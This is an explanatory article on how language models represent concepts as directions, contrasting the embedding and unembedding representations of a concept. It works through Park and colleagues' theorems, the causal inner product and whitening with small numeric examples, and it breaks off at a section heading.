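# Embedding and Unembedding Representations of the Same Concept in Language Models

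## What vectors does a language model attach to words and contexts?

A language model takes a piece of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It represents words and texts as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Much research is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept, such as the difference between male and female, corresponds to a direction among these vectors. Under this hypothesis, "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the way that "man" and "woman" do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

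A language model uses two kinds of vector to predict the next word. One kind summarises the text so far, and the other represents the candidate next words, with one vector for each word. A concept such as male/female can have a direction among the text vectors and another among the word vectors, and the two may differ. Researchers call the direction among the text vectors the concept's embedding representation, and the direction among the word vectors its unembedding representation.

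### From a word to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (both called "words" below). The example below follows the last word, "the", of the text "Long live the". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) used this prompt in experiments with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

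The model starts by looking up "the" in its input matrix, W_E, which has one row for every word in the vocabulary (about 32,000 rows in LLaMA-2). That row is the token embedding of "the". It is the same whether "the" follows "long live" or "shut", so at this point the vector carries no information about the surrounding text.

The vector then goes through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second part that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector. If h_ℓ is the vector on entering layer ℓ, and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is what the layer contributes, then

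h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, and the layers add contributions from "Long" and "live" to the one at "the".

After the last layer comes a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The result is the context embedding, λ(x), where x is the whole text so far. In a model with L layers, numbered from 0,

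λ(x) = Norm(h_0 + F_0(h_0) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))).

The vector that began as the row for "the" is now a summary of "Long live the", and the model uses it to score next words. The output matrix, W_U, holds an unembedding vector γ(y) for every word y. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, is the word's score, or logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total over the vocabulary. Since that total is the same for every word, papers usually leave it out and write

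P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

When one compares two words, the total drops out completely. For a pair such as y1 = "queen" and y0 = "king",

log [P(y1 | x) / P(y0 | x)] = λ(x) · γ(y1) − λ(x) · γ(y0) = λ(x) · (γ(y1) − γ(y0)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two words. For example, if "king" has a logit of 7 and "queen" a logit of 5, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are −2, so "king" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "queen", whatever the logits of the other words.

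Under this formula, only differences between unembedding vectors affect predictions. As Park and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every γ(y) leaves every probability unchanged. For a fixed pair of words, the log-odds are also an exactly linear function of λ(x), which is why the theory of concept directions starts from this formula.

The exactness holds only for λ(x) itself, after the final normalisation. Adding a vector to the residual stream just before that step also changes the normalisation's scaling factor. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because, apart from this variable scaling, one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices. Ignoring the scaling does little harm when finding which of two words is more probable, since rescaling λ(x) multiplies all log-odds by the same positive number. It matters more when predicting the size of an effect.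 The problem is more serious at earlier layers, because a change to the vector at layer 10, for example, also changes what every later layer adds.

### Three places where a concept can have a direction

A concept such as male/female can have a direction in the input matrix, the residual stream or the output matrix. Subtracting the token embedding of "king" from that of "queen" gives a direction in the input matrix. The corresponding direction in the output matrix is the difference between unembedding vectors, γ("queen") − γ("king"). Neither calculation requires running the model. To find a direction in the residual stream, one runs the model on texts such as "He is the" and "She is the", records the vectors at some layer, and subtracts. The result can differ from layer to layer. The context embedding λ(x) is the residual stream after the last layer and normalisation.

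All these vectors have the same number of entries, so any of them can be added together, but they do different jobs. In particular, W_U should not be expected to undo W_E, despite the name "unembedding". Elhage and colleagues explain why using a transformer with no layers. This model multiplies a word's token embedding directly by the output matrix, so the best it can do is learn which words tend to follow which. "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the token embedding of "Barack" needs a large dot product with the unembedding vector of "Obama". There is no particular reason for that token embedding to resemble the unembedding vector of "Barack", unless the model uses weight tying, in which one matrix serves both purposes and a word's two vectors are identical.

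The residual stream also does not simply interpolate between the embedding and unembedding matrices. Elhage and colleagues found that, in models with large vectors, token embeddings and unembedding vectors are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves most dimensions free for the layers to store other information. A concept's middle-layer direction could well lie in those dimensions, where the vectors of both matrices have only small components.

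### What "embedding" means

Papers use the word "embedding" for several of these vectors. Elhage and colleagues use it for the token embedding, a row of W_E. They note that many people also call the residual stream vectors "the embedding", but they avoid that usage because the vector at one position often holds information about other words in the text. Lee and colleagues write emb(x) for a hidden vector at whichever layer they are discussing. Park and colleagues reserve "embedding" for the context vector λ(x) at the end of the network.

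Most confusingly, Park and colleagues also call their embedding space the "input" space, meaning the space of input contexts. Their theorems relate λ(x) to W_U and do not involve W_E, but a reader who takes "input" to refer to the input matrix will conclude that they relate W_E to W_U.

From here on, "token embedding" means a row of W_E, "context embedding" means λ(x), and "unembedding vector" means γ(y). Vectors between the token embedding and the context embedding are residual stream vectors at a stated layer. Following Park and colleagues, "embedding representation" means a concept's direction among context embeddings.

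### Directions, probes, steering vectors and the logit lens

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that can vary while everything else stays fixed, such as the language of a word whose meaning is unchanged. The usual way to find a concept's direction among word vectors is to take word pairs that differ only in that concept, called counterfactual pairs (king/queen, man/woman), subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and average the differences. Some concepts have no single direction. For example, Lee and colleagues cite work finding that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

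A probe is a linear function, w · h + b, that estimates a concept from a vector h inside the model. Researchers normally fit w and b to labelled examples, such as vectors from French and Spanish texts. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Results also depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games, in which linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for "black or white stone" but 99% for "my stone or yours". Probes also pick up correlations in their training data. Park and colleagues give the example of a French probe that would partly be a gender probe if the French texts in its training sample were mostly about men.

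A steering vector v is added to a representation h inside the model while it runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The aim is to change one concept in the output, such as switching the language from English to French, while leaving the rest unchanged. Because steering changes the computation, it can provide causal evidence that a probe cannot.

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to a middle layer's vector h_ℓ, as if it were the last layer's, and looks at which words score highest. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, but it breaks down on some other models. For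 BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top-scoring word was often the input word itself. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average word frequencies under the lens differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small Pythia model and one with 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

They partly blame what they call representational drift, meaning that the same feature may take a different form at different depths. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer and applies it before the output matrix. Even when a lens works, later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a version of these tools for non-experts. For concept directions, this means that the output matrix fits the last layer, and its fit to earlier layers varies by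 model.

### The precedent in word2vec

Separate input and output vectors are older than the transformer. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, worked with the skip-gram model, part of the word2vec software, which learns word vectors by predicting the words that occur near a given word. Every word w has an input vector v(w) and an output vector v′(w), and the probability of seeing word o near word i is

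P(o | i) ∝ exp(v′(o) · v(i)).

This is the transformer's softmax formula with v(i) in place of λ(x). *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014) describes the input vector as a row of one weight matrix and the output vector as a column of another. Word2vec has no layers between these matrices, so a word's input vector serves as both token embedding and context embedding.

Word2vec also made concept directions well known. In the vectors that Mikolov and colleagues trained, "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Their best 300-dimensional model solved 61% of such analogies, with the question words excluded from the possible answers. The pattern is inconsistent, however. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another method for training word vectors, scored 75% on one such analogy test and under 30% on a larger and more varied one.

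The analogies use only the input vectors, since users normally discard the output vectors. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, examined both sets, using 50-dimensional vectors trained for about 70,000 words on Wikipedia text. They call the output vectors "context vectors" or "context embeddings", although these play nearly the opposite role to λ(x). They found that the input vectors lie in a narrow cone and the output vectors point almost the opposite way. In GloVe, the two sets are close to noisy copies of each other.

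This may seem odd, because the training window is symmetrical and a word and its neighbour soon swap roles. Mimno and Thompson trace the effect to negative sampling, a shortcut that avoids summing over the whole vocabulary. For each real pair of neighbours, training pulls an input vector and an output vector together and pushes the input vector away from the output vectors of several randomly chosen words. Early in training the pushes outnumber the pulls, and the input and output vectors separate. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of random words from 1 to 15, the input vectors bunched together more tightly.

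So training can place the two sets of vectors very differently even when the data are symmetric between the two sides. This result is weaker evidence about concepts, because a concept's direction is a difference between vectors, and subtracting cancels any component that all the words share. The king–queen differences on the two sides could still agree.

### Using a direction on the other side

These directions are easier to get from the output matrix, where a list of word pairs is enough. Getting them from context embeddings requires pairs of texts that differ in only one concept, and Park and colleagues found such pairs hard to obtain in practice. This makes it tempting to take a direction from the output matrix and add it somewhere inside the model.

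Lee and colleagues stress that the mathematical results cover only the last layer. In experiments, however, probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, for example at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. A direction from the output matrix may therefore have to be transferred from words to contexts, and then from the last layer to an earlier one. This raises the question of whether a direction found for words can be used for contexts, or the reverse.

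## Why does one concept have two directions?

Reading a concept from a context and changing it are different tasks, and each needs its own direction. The direction for reading gender is one whose dot product with the context embedding λ(x) shows whether "queen" or "king" is the likelier next word. The direction for changing gender alone is one that, when added to λ(x), raises "queen" against "king" without also raising "roi", the French word for king. Park and colleagues defined each direction and proved a theorem about it. This section covers only λ(x), where the softmax formula is exact.

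### Concepts as variables

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable W that depends on the context and affects the next word. W takes one of two values, 0 or 1, in a fixed order. For the concept male⇒female, 0 is male and 1 is female. Reversing the order reverses the sign of the concept's direction. They write the two words of a counterfactual pair as Y(0) and Y(1), here "king" and "queen".

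The hidden variable comes from an earlier paper on image generators, *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023). There, the hidden variables represent everything about an image that matters to a person writing its caption. For example, whether the image shows a mathematician is a concept, but whether its fourteenth pixel is red is not.

Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if there is an output Y(w, z) for every combination of their values. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because the same word cannot be changed into both French and Russian. Wang and colleagues give a subtler example of inseparable concepts in images, deer/human and male/female. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a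 picture shows sex independently of species. Their method for editing one concept at a time failed on this pair.

### The direction that reads a concept

Definition 2.1 in Park and colleagues covers the output side. A vector γ_W is the unembedding representation of W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ_W, with α > 0.

The number α may vary from pair to pair. For example, the difference between "queen" and "king" may be twice as long as the difference between "woman" and "man", but both must point the same way. Doubling or halving γ_W doesn't break the definition, so γ_W has a direction and a sign but no fixed length.

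Theorem 2.2 follows in one step, by putting this difference into the log-odds formula:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ(x) · γ_W.

So a single number, λ(x) · γ_W, determines which word is more likely in every pair that expresses the concept, and α scales the log-odds. If this number is 0.5, a pair with α = 2 has log-odds of 1, which gives the female word a 73% chance against the male one. A pair with α = 4 has log-odds of 2, which raises the chance to 88%.

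The theorem covers only the choice within a pair of words. It gives the probability that the next word is "queen" given that it is either "king" or "queen", but not how likely the model is to produce one of those two words.

### Why adding the same direction leaks

Adding a vector δ to λ(x) changes the log-odds of every gender pair by α δ · γ_W and the log-odds of every language pair by α′ δ · γ_Z, where Z is English⇒French and α′ is that pair's own multiplier. Setting δ = γ_W raises the log-odds of the female words, because γ_W · γ_W is positive. It also changes the log-odds of the language pairs by an amount proportional to γ_W · γ_Z, which Definition 2.1 does not require to be zero.

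An invented model with two-dimensional vectors and four words shows the problem. Let the unembedding vectors be

γ("king") = (0, 0), γ("queen") = (1, 0), γ("roi") = (1, 1), γ("reine") = (2, 1).

"Queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" both equal (1, 0), so gender has the direction (1, 0). Language has the direction (1, 1), which is both "roi" minus "king" and "reine" minus "queen". Definition 2.1 holds exactly for both concepts.

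Adding c(1, 0), a step of size c in the gender direction, to the context vector leaves the logit of "king" unchanged, raises the logits of "queen" and "roi" by c, and raises the logit of "reine" by 2c. The step makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", as intended, but it does the same for "roi", so the model also becomes more likely to write French.

### The direction that changes a concept

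To find a direction without this side effect, Park and colleagues start from contexts instead of words. Their example is a pair such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Call the two context embeddings λ_0 and λ_1. Definition 2.3 puts two conditions on such a pair:

P(W=1 | λ_1) / P(W=1 | λ_0) > 1,

P(W, Z | λ_1) / P(W, Z | λ_0) = P(W | λ_1) / P(W | λ_0) for every Z causally separable from W.

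The first condition is that the second context makes the female value more likely. The second can be rearranged as P(Z | W, λ_1) = P(Z | W, λ_0), so once the gender of the next word is known, the chance that the word is French must be the same in both contexts. "He is the" and "Elle est la" (French for "she is the") would fail this condition because the language changes along with the gender. A vector λ_W is the embedding representation of W if, for every pair of contexts that meets both conditions, λ_1 − λ_0 is a positive multiple of λ_W.

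This definition does not mention γ_W, but Lemma 2.4 links the two directions:

λ_W · γ_W > 0, and λ_W · γ_Z = 0 for every Z causally separable from W.

The proof translates the conditions on contexts into conditions on word pairs, using only the four words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If the next word is male, it is "king" or "roi", depending on the language. The second condition therefore requires the log-odds of "roi" against "king" to be equal in the two contexts. By Theorem 2.2, the difference between those log-odds is a positive number times (λ_1 − λ_0) · γ_Z, so this dot product is zero. Similarly, the first condition requires the log-odds of "queen" against "king" to rise, so (λ_1 − λ_0) · γ_W is positive. Since λ_1 − λ_0 is a positive multiple of λ_W, λ_W · γ_Z is also zero and λ_W · γ_W is also positive, which proves the lemma.

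In the four-word model, the lemma is enough to find λ_W. A vector (a, b) has a dot product of a + b with the language direction, which must be zero, so b = −a. Its dot product with the gender direction is a, which must be positive. The direction that changes gender is therefore (1, −1), while the direction that measures it is (1, 0). Adding c(1, −1) to an embedding raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by c and leaves those of "king" and "roi" unchanged.

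The table gives the resulting probabilities for a context with λ(x) = (−1, −1), which favours "king", and a step of c = 2.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Before | After adding (2, 0) | After adding (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 64.4% | 13.4% | 23.7% |
| queen | (1, 0) | 23.7% | 36.6% | 64.4% |
| roi | (1, 1) | 8.7% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| reine | (2, 1) | 3.2% | 36.6% | 8.7% |
| both female words | | 26.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
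| both French words | | 11.9% | 50.0% | 11.9% |

Both steps have the same effect on gender. The first step also turns a mostly English context into one where French and English are equally likely.

Theorem 2.5 generalises the second step. For any context vector λ and any number c,

(λ + cλ_W) · γ_Z = λ · γ_Z + c λ_W · γ_Z = λ · γ_Z,

because the last product is zero by the lemma. The log-odds of every language pair stay the same however large c is. For gender, the corresponding term is c λ_W · γ_W, which grows steadily with c. The result holds even for vectors that no real text would produce, since the softmax formula treats all vectors alike.

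Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made this property the definition in a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They call a direction a linear representation of W if moving any context vector along it makes W=1 more likely and leaves the probabilities of other concepts unchanged, including both subordinate and separable ones. For instance, dog⇒cat is subordinate to the concept of being a mammal, so moving along a "mammal" direction must not change the relative probability of "cat" and "dog".

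The two directions can be the same. If the French words in the example had the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1), language would have the direction (0, 1), at right angles to gender. Then (1, 0) would meet both conditions of the lemma, and the same direction would work for both reading and changing gender. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a concept "matched" if its directions in the two spaces are the same. In general, γ_W can replace λ_W only if it is at right angles to the output directions of all separable concepts.

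Computing λ_W is harder in a real model. For the lemma's conditions to determine it, W needs one fewer separable concept than the model has dimensions, and the output directions of those concepts must form a basis together with γ_W. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so W would need 4,095 such concepts. Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27, including gender. Even if the other 26 were all separable from gender, a 4,070-dimensional space of vectors would satisfy the zero conditions, and half of those vectors would also make the female words more likely relative to the male words. They instead compute λ_W with the causal inner product, which they estimate from the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.

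### Constant log-odds and changing probabilities

Park and colleagues summarize Theorem 2.5 by saying that adding λ_W does not change the probability of off-target concepts. The theorem itself shows only that the relative probabilities of two words that differ only in an off-target concept stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the words' individual probabilities can still change a lot, because the probabilities of all words in the vocabulary must sum to one.

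Adding a fifth word to the example shows this. Let "friend", which has no gender, have the unembedding vector (3, 0). Its probability in the starting context is 3%. Adding (2, −2) raises its logit by 6, against 2 for "queen", and its probability rises to 83%. The odds of "queen" against "king" still rise about 7.4-fold, and the odds of "roi" against "king" stay constant, as the theorem requires. But the probability of "queen" falls from 23% to 11%, and the total probability of the two French words falls from about 12% to 2%.

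According to Park, Nief and colleagues, a change of gender in a context such as "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The lemma does not guarantee this, because it constrains λ_W only through differences within word pairs, and "friend" belongs to no gender pair.

They also note that equal changes in log-odds can change probabilities by very different amounts. An increase from 0 to 1 raises a word's probability within its pair from 50% to 73%, while an increase from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. So a plot in which one log-odds rises and another stays flat supports the theorem, but judging how cleanly the output has changed also requires the full set of probabilities.

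### Why a trained probe can differ from γ_W

A probe for French and γ_Z, where Z is again English⇒French, both give linear functions of the context vector λ(x). The probe estimates whether the text is labeled "French", while λ(x) · γ_Z determines the odds of "roi" against "king". Gender does not affect these odds because both words have the same gender.

In the earlier example, most of the French texts in the probe's training sample are about men, so male words tend to score higher in them. If the language score alone does not separate the texts perfectly, a classifier can make fewer errors by also using the gender score. The fitted vector then resembles γ_Z − kγ_W for some positive k, with a minus sign because γ_W points towards female. This probe works on similar data but does worse on French texts about women. Park and colleagues suggest that γ_W may be an "ideal probing representation",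 because it is built from word pairs and is unaffected by correlations among texts.

Park, Nief and colleagues found a related weakness in probes built from contexts. In Gemma-3-4B (a language model) and MetaCLIP-2 (a model that matches captions to images), they computed each probe direction as the average difference between two groups of context embeddings, such as those that predict English words and those that predict French ones. These directions separated new contexts well. With an accurate probe, vectors with the same score should also have the same concept probability. But steered context vectors usually had a lower probability of the target concept than real contexts with the same score. The score therefore depended on something besides the concept, which showed up once steering moved the vectors outside their usual range.

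A probe can separate a concept's two values well even if the concept has no common direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this distinction for image models. Suppose the first members of three counterfactual pairs all have a first coordinate of 0, and the second members all have a first coordinate of 1. A probe on that coordinate separates them perfectly. But the differences within the pairs could be (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in very different directions, so Definition 2.1 fails.

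### What the definitions assume

The theory covers concepts with two opposed values, but many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, and Lee and colleagues point out that it has no obvious counterfactual word. In the published version of the follow-up, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to such features by giving each one its own vector. They estimated these vectors for more than 900 related concepts from WordNet, a database of word relations, in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

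Each word in a pair must also be a single token, or it has no unembedding vector. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues had to leave out that word and every pair with the same problem. This left 11 pairs for male⇒female and only 4 for pronoun⇒possessive (such as "he" and "his"), compared with 63 for noun⇒plural. Some short words are also pieces of other words, which is a second source of noise that they could not remove. For example, the French word "est" (east) appears inside "estuary" and "estrange", so its vector has to serve those words too. The single-token limit also applies to the extension to categories, according to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which gives the example of "Babe Ruth", a member of the category "baseball player" whose name is more than one token.

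The most restrictive assumption is that the next word reveals the concept's value. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that this fails for truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word in it is untruthful. They add that one pair of words can express several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. One of the 15 prompts that Park and colleagues used to test changes of gender is about playing cards: "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the".

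Averaging over pairs reduces this ambiguity, since "actor" and "actress" differ in gender, as "king" and "queen" do, but start with the same letter. With only 11 pairs, some ambiguity may remain. So γ_W avoids the correlations in a set of texts but can pick up accidental features of a short word list. Nguyen and Leng instead use differences between the model's internal vectors for contrasting prompts. This lets them study concepts like truthfulness, but the prompts must differ only in the intended concept. Park and colleagues used word pairs because of this difficulty.

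## How does the causal inner product turn one direction into the other?

Park and colleagues compute a matrix from the output matrix and multiply γ_W by it to get λ_W, without searching for pairs of texts. The computed matrix defines an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They need a special inner product because the usual one has no fixed meaning for these vectors. Their theorems again concern the context embedding λ(x) at the end of the network.

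### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. But a model's predictions do not determine the cosines between its vectors. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace the vectors as follows:

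g(y) = Aγ(y) + β, l(x) = A^(−T)λ(x),

where A^(−T) is the transposed inverse of A. The new logits are

l(x) · g(y) = λ(x) · γ(y) + l(x) · β,

because A^(−T) and A cancel in the dot product. The extra term is the same for every word, so every probability stays the same.

In the four-word model of the previous section, gender has the direction (1, 0) and language has (1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1). Applying A leaves gender at (1, 0) but moves language to (−2, 1), which changes the cosine to −0.89. The context vector (−1, −1) becomes (−1, −4), and the logits of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are still 0, −1, −2 and −3. If the −3 in A were −1, the two directions would be at right angles.

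The training objective depends only on the probabilities a model produces, so it is the same for all of these versions. A^(−T) also changes the angles between context vectors. But the dot product of a context vector with the difference between two output vectors stays the same, because it is the log-odds between the two tokens. As Park and colleagues conclude, there is no obvious reason why ordinary cosines within either space should be meaningful.

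### An inner product for output directions

An inner product generalises the dot product by placing a matrix between the two vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = u^T M v.

M must be symmetric and must give every nonzero vector a positive length. If M is the identity matrix I, the inner product is the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one for which ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. They require M to put the gender and language directions at right angles, on the intuition that concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. The inner product also gives γ_W a length, which it lacked before, and they scale γ_W so that ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩ = 1.

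Theorem 3.2 connects this to the other space. Fix γ_W and take its inner product with any difference v between output vectors. The result is a number that depends linearly on v. A context vector λ also assigns a number to every v, namely the log-odds λ · v. So M pairs each output direction with the context vector that assigns the same numbers, a correspondence that mathematicians call the Riesz isomorphism. Park and colleagues prove that the partner of γ_W is λ_W. In matrices,

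⟨γ_W, v⟩ = γ_W^T M v = (Mγ_W) · v, so λ_W = Mγ_W.

The proof checks that Mγ_W satisfies the two conditions of Lemma 2.4. The product (Mγ_W) · γ_W equals ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩, which is positive, and (Mγ_W) · γ_Z equals ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩, which is zero by the definition of M. The theorem assumes that W has enough separable concepts for these conditions to determine λ_W.

This proof takes M as given. In principle, one could estimate the output directions of many concepts and solve for the M that makes every separable pair orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it needs too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate.

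### Estimating the matrix from the vocabulary

To get around this, they consider a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, Assumption 3.3 is that if W and Z are causally separable and γ is the vector of the random word, then the scores λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ are independent. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the scores are uncorrelated.

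The word must be drawn from the word list, since separable concepts may well be correlated in running text. In the four-word model, λ_W is (1, −1) and gives "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" the gender scores 0, 1, 0 and 1. For language, λ_Z is (0, 1) and the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each combination of gender and language scores occurs once, so the assumption holds exactly.

Theorem 3.4 also assumes that there are d concepts, where d is the number of dimensions, that are all causally separable from one another and whose output directions form a basis. G is the matrix whose columns are these directions, scaled to length 1 under M.

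1. The columns of G have length 1 and are at right angles under M, so G^T M G = I. Solving for M gives M = G^(−T) G^(−1), or M^(−1) = GG^T.
2. By Theorem 3.2, concept i has the embedding representation Mγ_i. The covariance between the scores of concepts i and j is therefore γ_i^T M Cov(γ) M γ_j, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Assumption 3.3 makes this zero for any two different concepts. So G^T M Cov(γ) M G is a diagonal matrix. Call it D^(−1). Its entries are the variances of the concept scores.
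3. Substituting M from step 1 turns this into Cov(γ) = G D^(−1) G^T, which one can also write as G^T Cov(γ)^(−1) G = D.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute Cov(γ), but G and D are still unknown. Park and colleagues set D = I, which makes the equation in step 3 Cov(γ) = GG^T. By step 1 this is M^(−1), so G is no longer needed:

M = Cov(γ)^(−1) and λ_W = Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W.

### What the choice of D affects

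Setting D = I assumes that every basis concept's score has variance 1 across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for picking D. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, and the right angles between basis concepts fix only d(d−1)/2 of them. That leaves d free numbers, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2.

For the d basis concepts, this freedom affects only the length of the steering vector. By step 3, Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_i = D_ii Mγ_i for each of these concepts, where D_ii is positive, so the inverse covariance gives the correct direction whatever D is.

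The cosine between concepts that are not separable depends on D. For the four words, the matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8) and the matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 20) are both causal inner products, and both send the gender direction (1, 0) to (4, −4). But the cosine between the gender direction and the step from "king" to "reine", which changes both gender and language, is 0.71 under the first and 0.45 under the second. In a real model, the measured similarity between French⇒German and French⇒Spanish would also depend partly on the choice of D = I.

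### The four-word example completed

The four vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have the mean (1, 0.5). Their covariance matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by the gender direction gives

Cov(γ)^(−1) (1, 0) = (4, −4),

which points along (1, −1), the direction that the lemma gave. The language direction (1, 1) goes to (0, 4). Adding a multiple of (0, 4) to a context vector raises the logits of both French words equally and leaves the odds within each gender pair alone.

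The calculation gives the correct direction, (1, −1), because the four words satisfy Assumption 3.3 exactly. Adding the fifth word from the previous section, "friend", with the vector (3, 0), breaks the assumption. Its gender score is 3 and its language score is 0, which makes the two scores negatively correlated across the five words. The covariance of the five vectors has the rows (1.04, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.24), and the same calculation now gives a multiple of (6, −1). A step in that direction changes the log-odds of the language pairs five-sixths as much as those of the gender pairs. The correct direction is still (1, −1), because the lemma depends only on the gender and language pairs. One word out of 32,000 would have far less influence, but a real vocabulary has to satisfy the assumption at least approximately for the estimate to work.

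### Whitening

Instead of using a new inner product, one can change the coordinates so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. This takes a matrix A with A^T A = M. Park and colleagues use A = M^(1/2), which under D = I is Cov(γ)^(−1/2). The new vectors are

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]), l(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* writes out the word side in this form. Subtracting the average is a choice of β and has no effect on predictions. The step is called whitening, because afterwards the vectors have the same variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.

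In these coordinates the two representations of a concept coincide:

Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ_W = Cov(γ)^(1/2) Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) γ_W.

For the four words, the matrix A with rows (2, −2) and (0, 2) also satisfies A^T A = M and gives round numbers. A moves "king" to (−1, −1), "queen" to (1, −1), "roi" to (−1, 1) and "reine" to (1, 1). The words form a square, with gender on the horizontal axis and language on the vertical. The output direction (1, 0) and the context direction (4, −4) both become (2, 0). M^(1/2) would give the same square, rotated.

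The covariance also removes the ambiguity that ordinary cosines suffer from. Suppose that someone replaces every γ(y) by Aγ(y), for any invertible A. The covariance becomes A Cov(γ) A^T, and the calculation now gives

(A Cov(γ) A^T)^(−1) Aγ_W = A^(−T) Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W = A^(−T) λ_W.

This is λ_W after the matching change to the context vectors, so two models with equivalent vectors have equivalent steering directions and the same whitened cosines.

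### The recipe for a real model

For a trained model, the steps are:

1. Average the differences between unembedding vectors over the counterfactual pairs for W. Call the average d_W.
2. Subtract the mean row from every row of the output matrix to get a matrix C with n rows. The covariance is Cov(γ) = C^T C / n. Every token counts once, including fragments of words.
3. Divide d_W by the square root of d_W^T Cov(γ)^(−1) d_W. This gives γ_W.
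4. Compute λ_W = Cov(γ)^(−1) γ_W.
5. Add αλ_W to λ(x), after the final normalisation.

No step needs example texts or any training. LLaMA-2's covariance matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, and the 32,000 tokens are more than enough to make it invertible unless some directions go unused.

Step 3 makes α easy to interpret. Since λ_W · γ_W is now 1, adding αλ_W raises the log-odds of a word pair by α times that pair's multiplier from Definition 2.1. The largest α that Park and colleagues used in their LLaMA-2 tests was 0.4. For a pair with a multiplier of 10, this adds 4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 55.

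### Features without an opposite, and hierarchies

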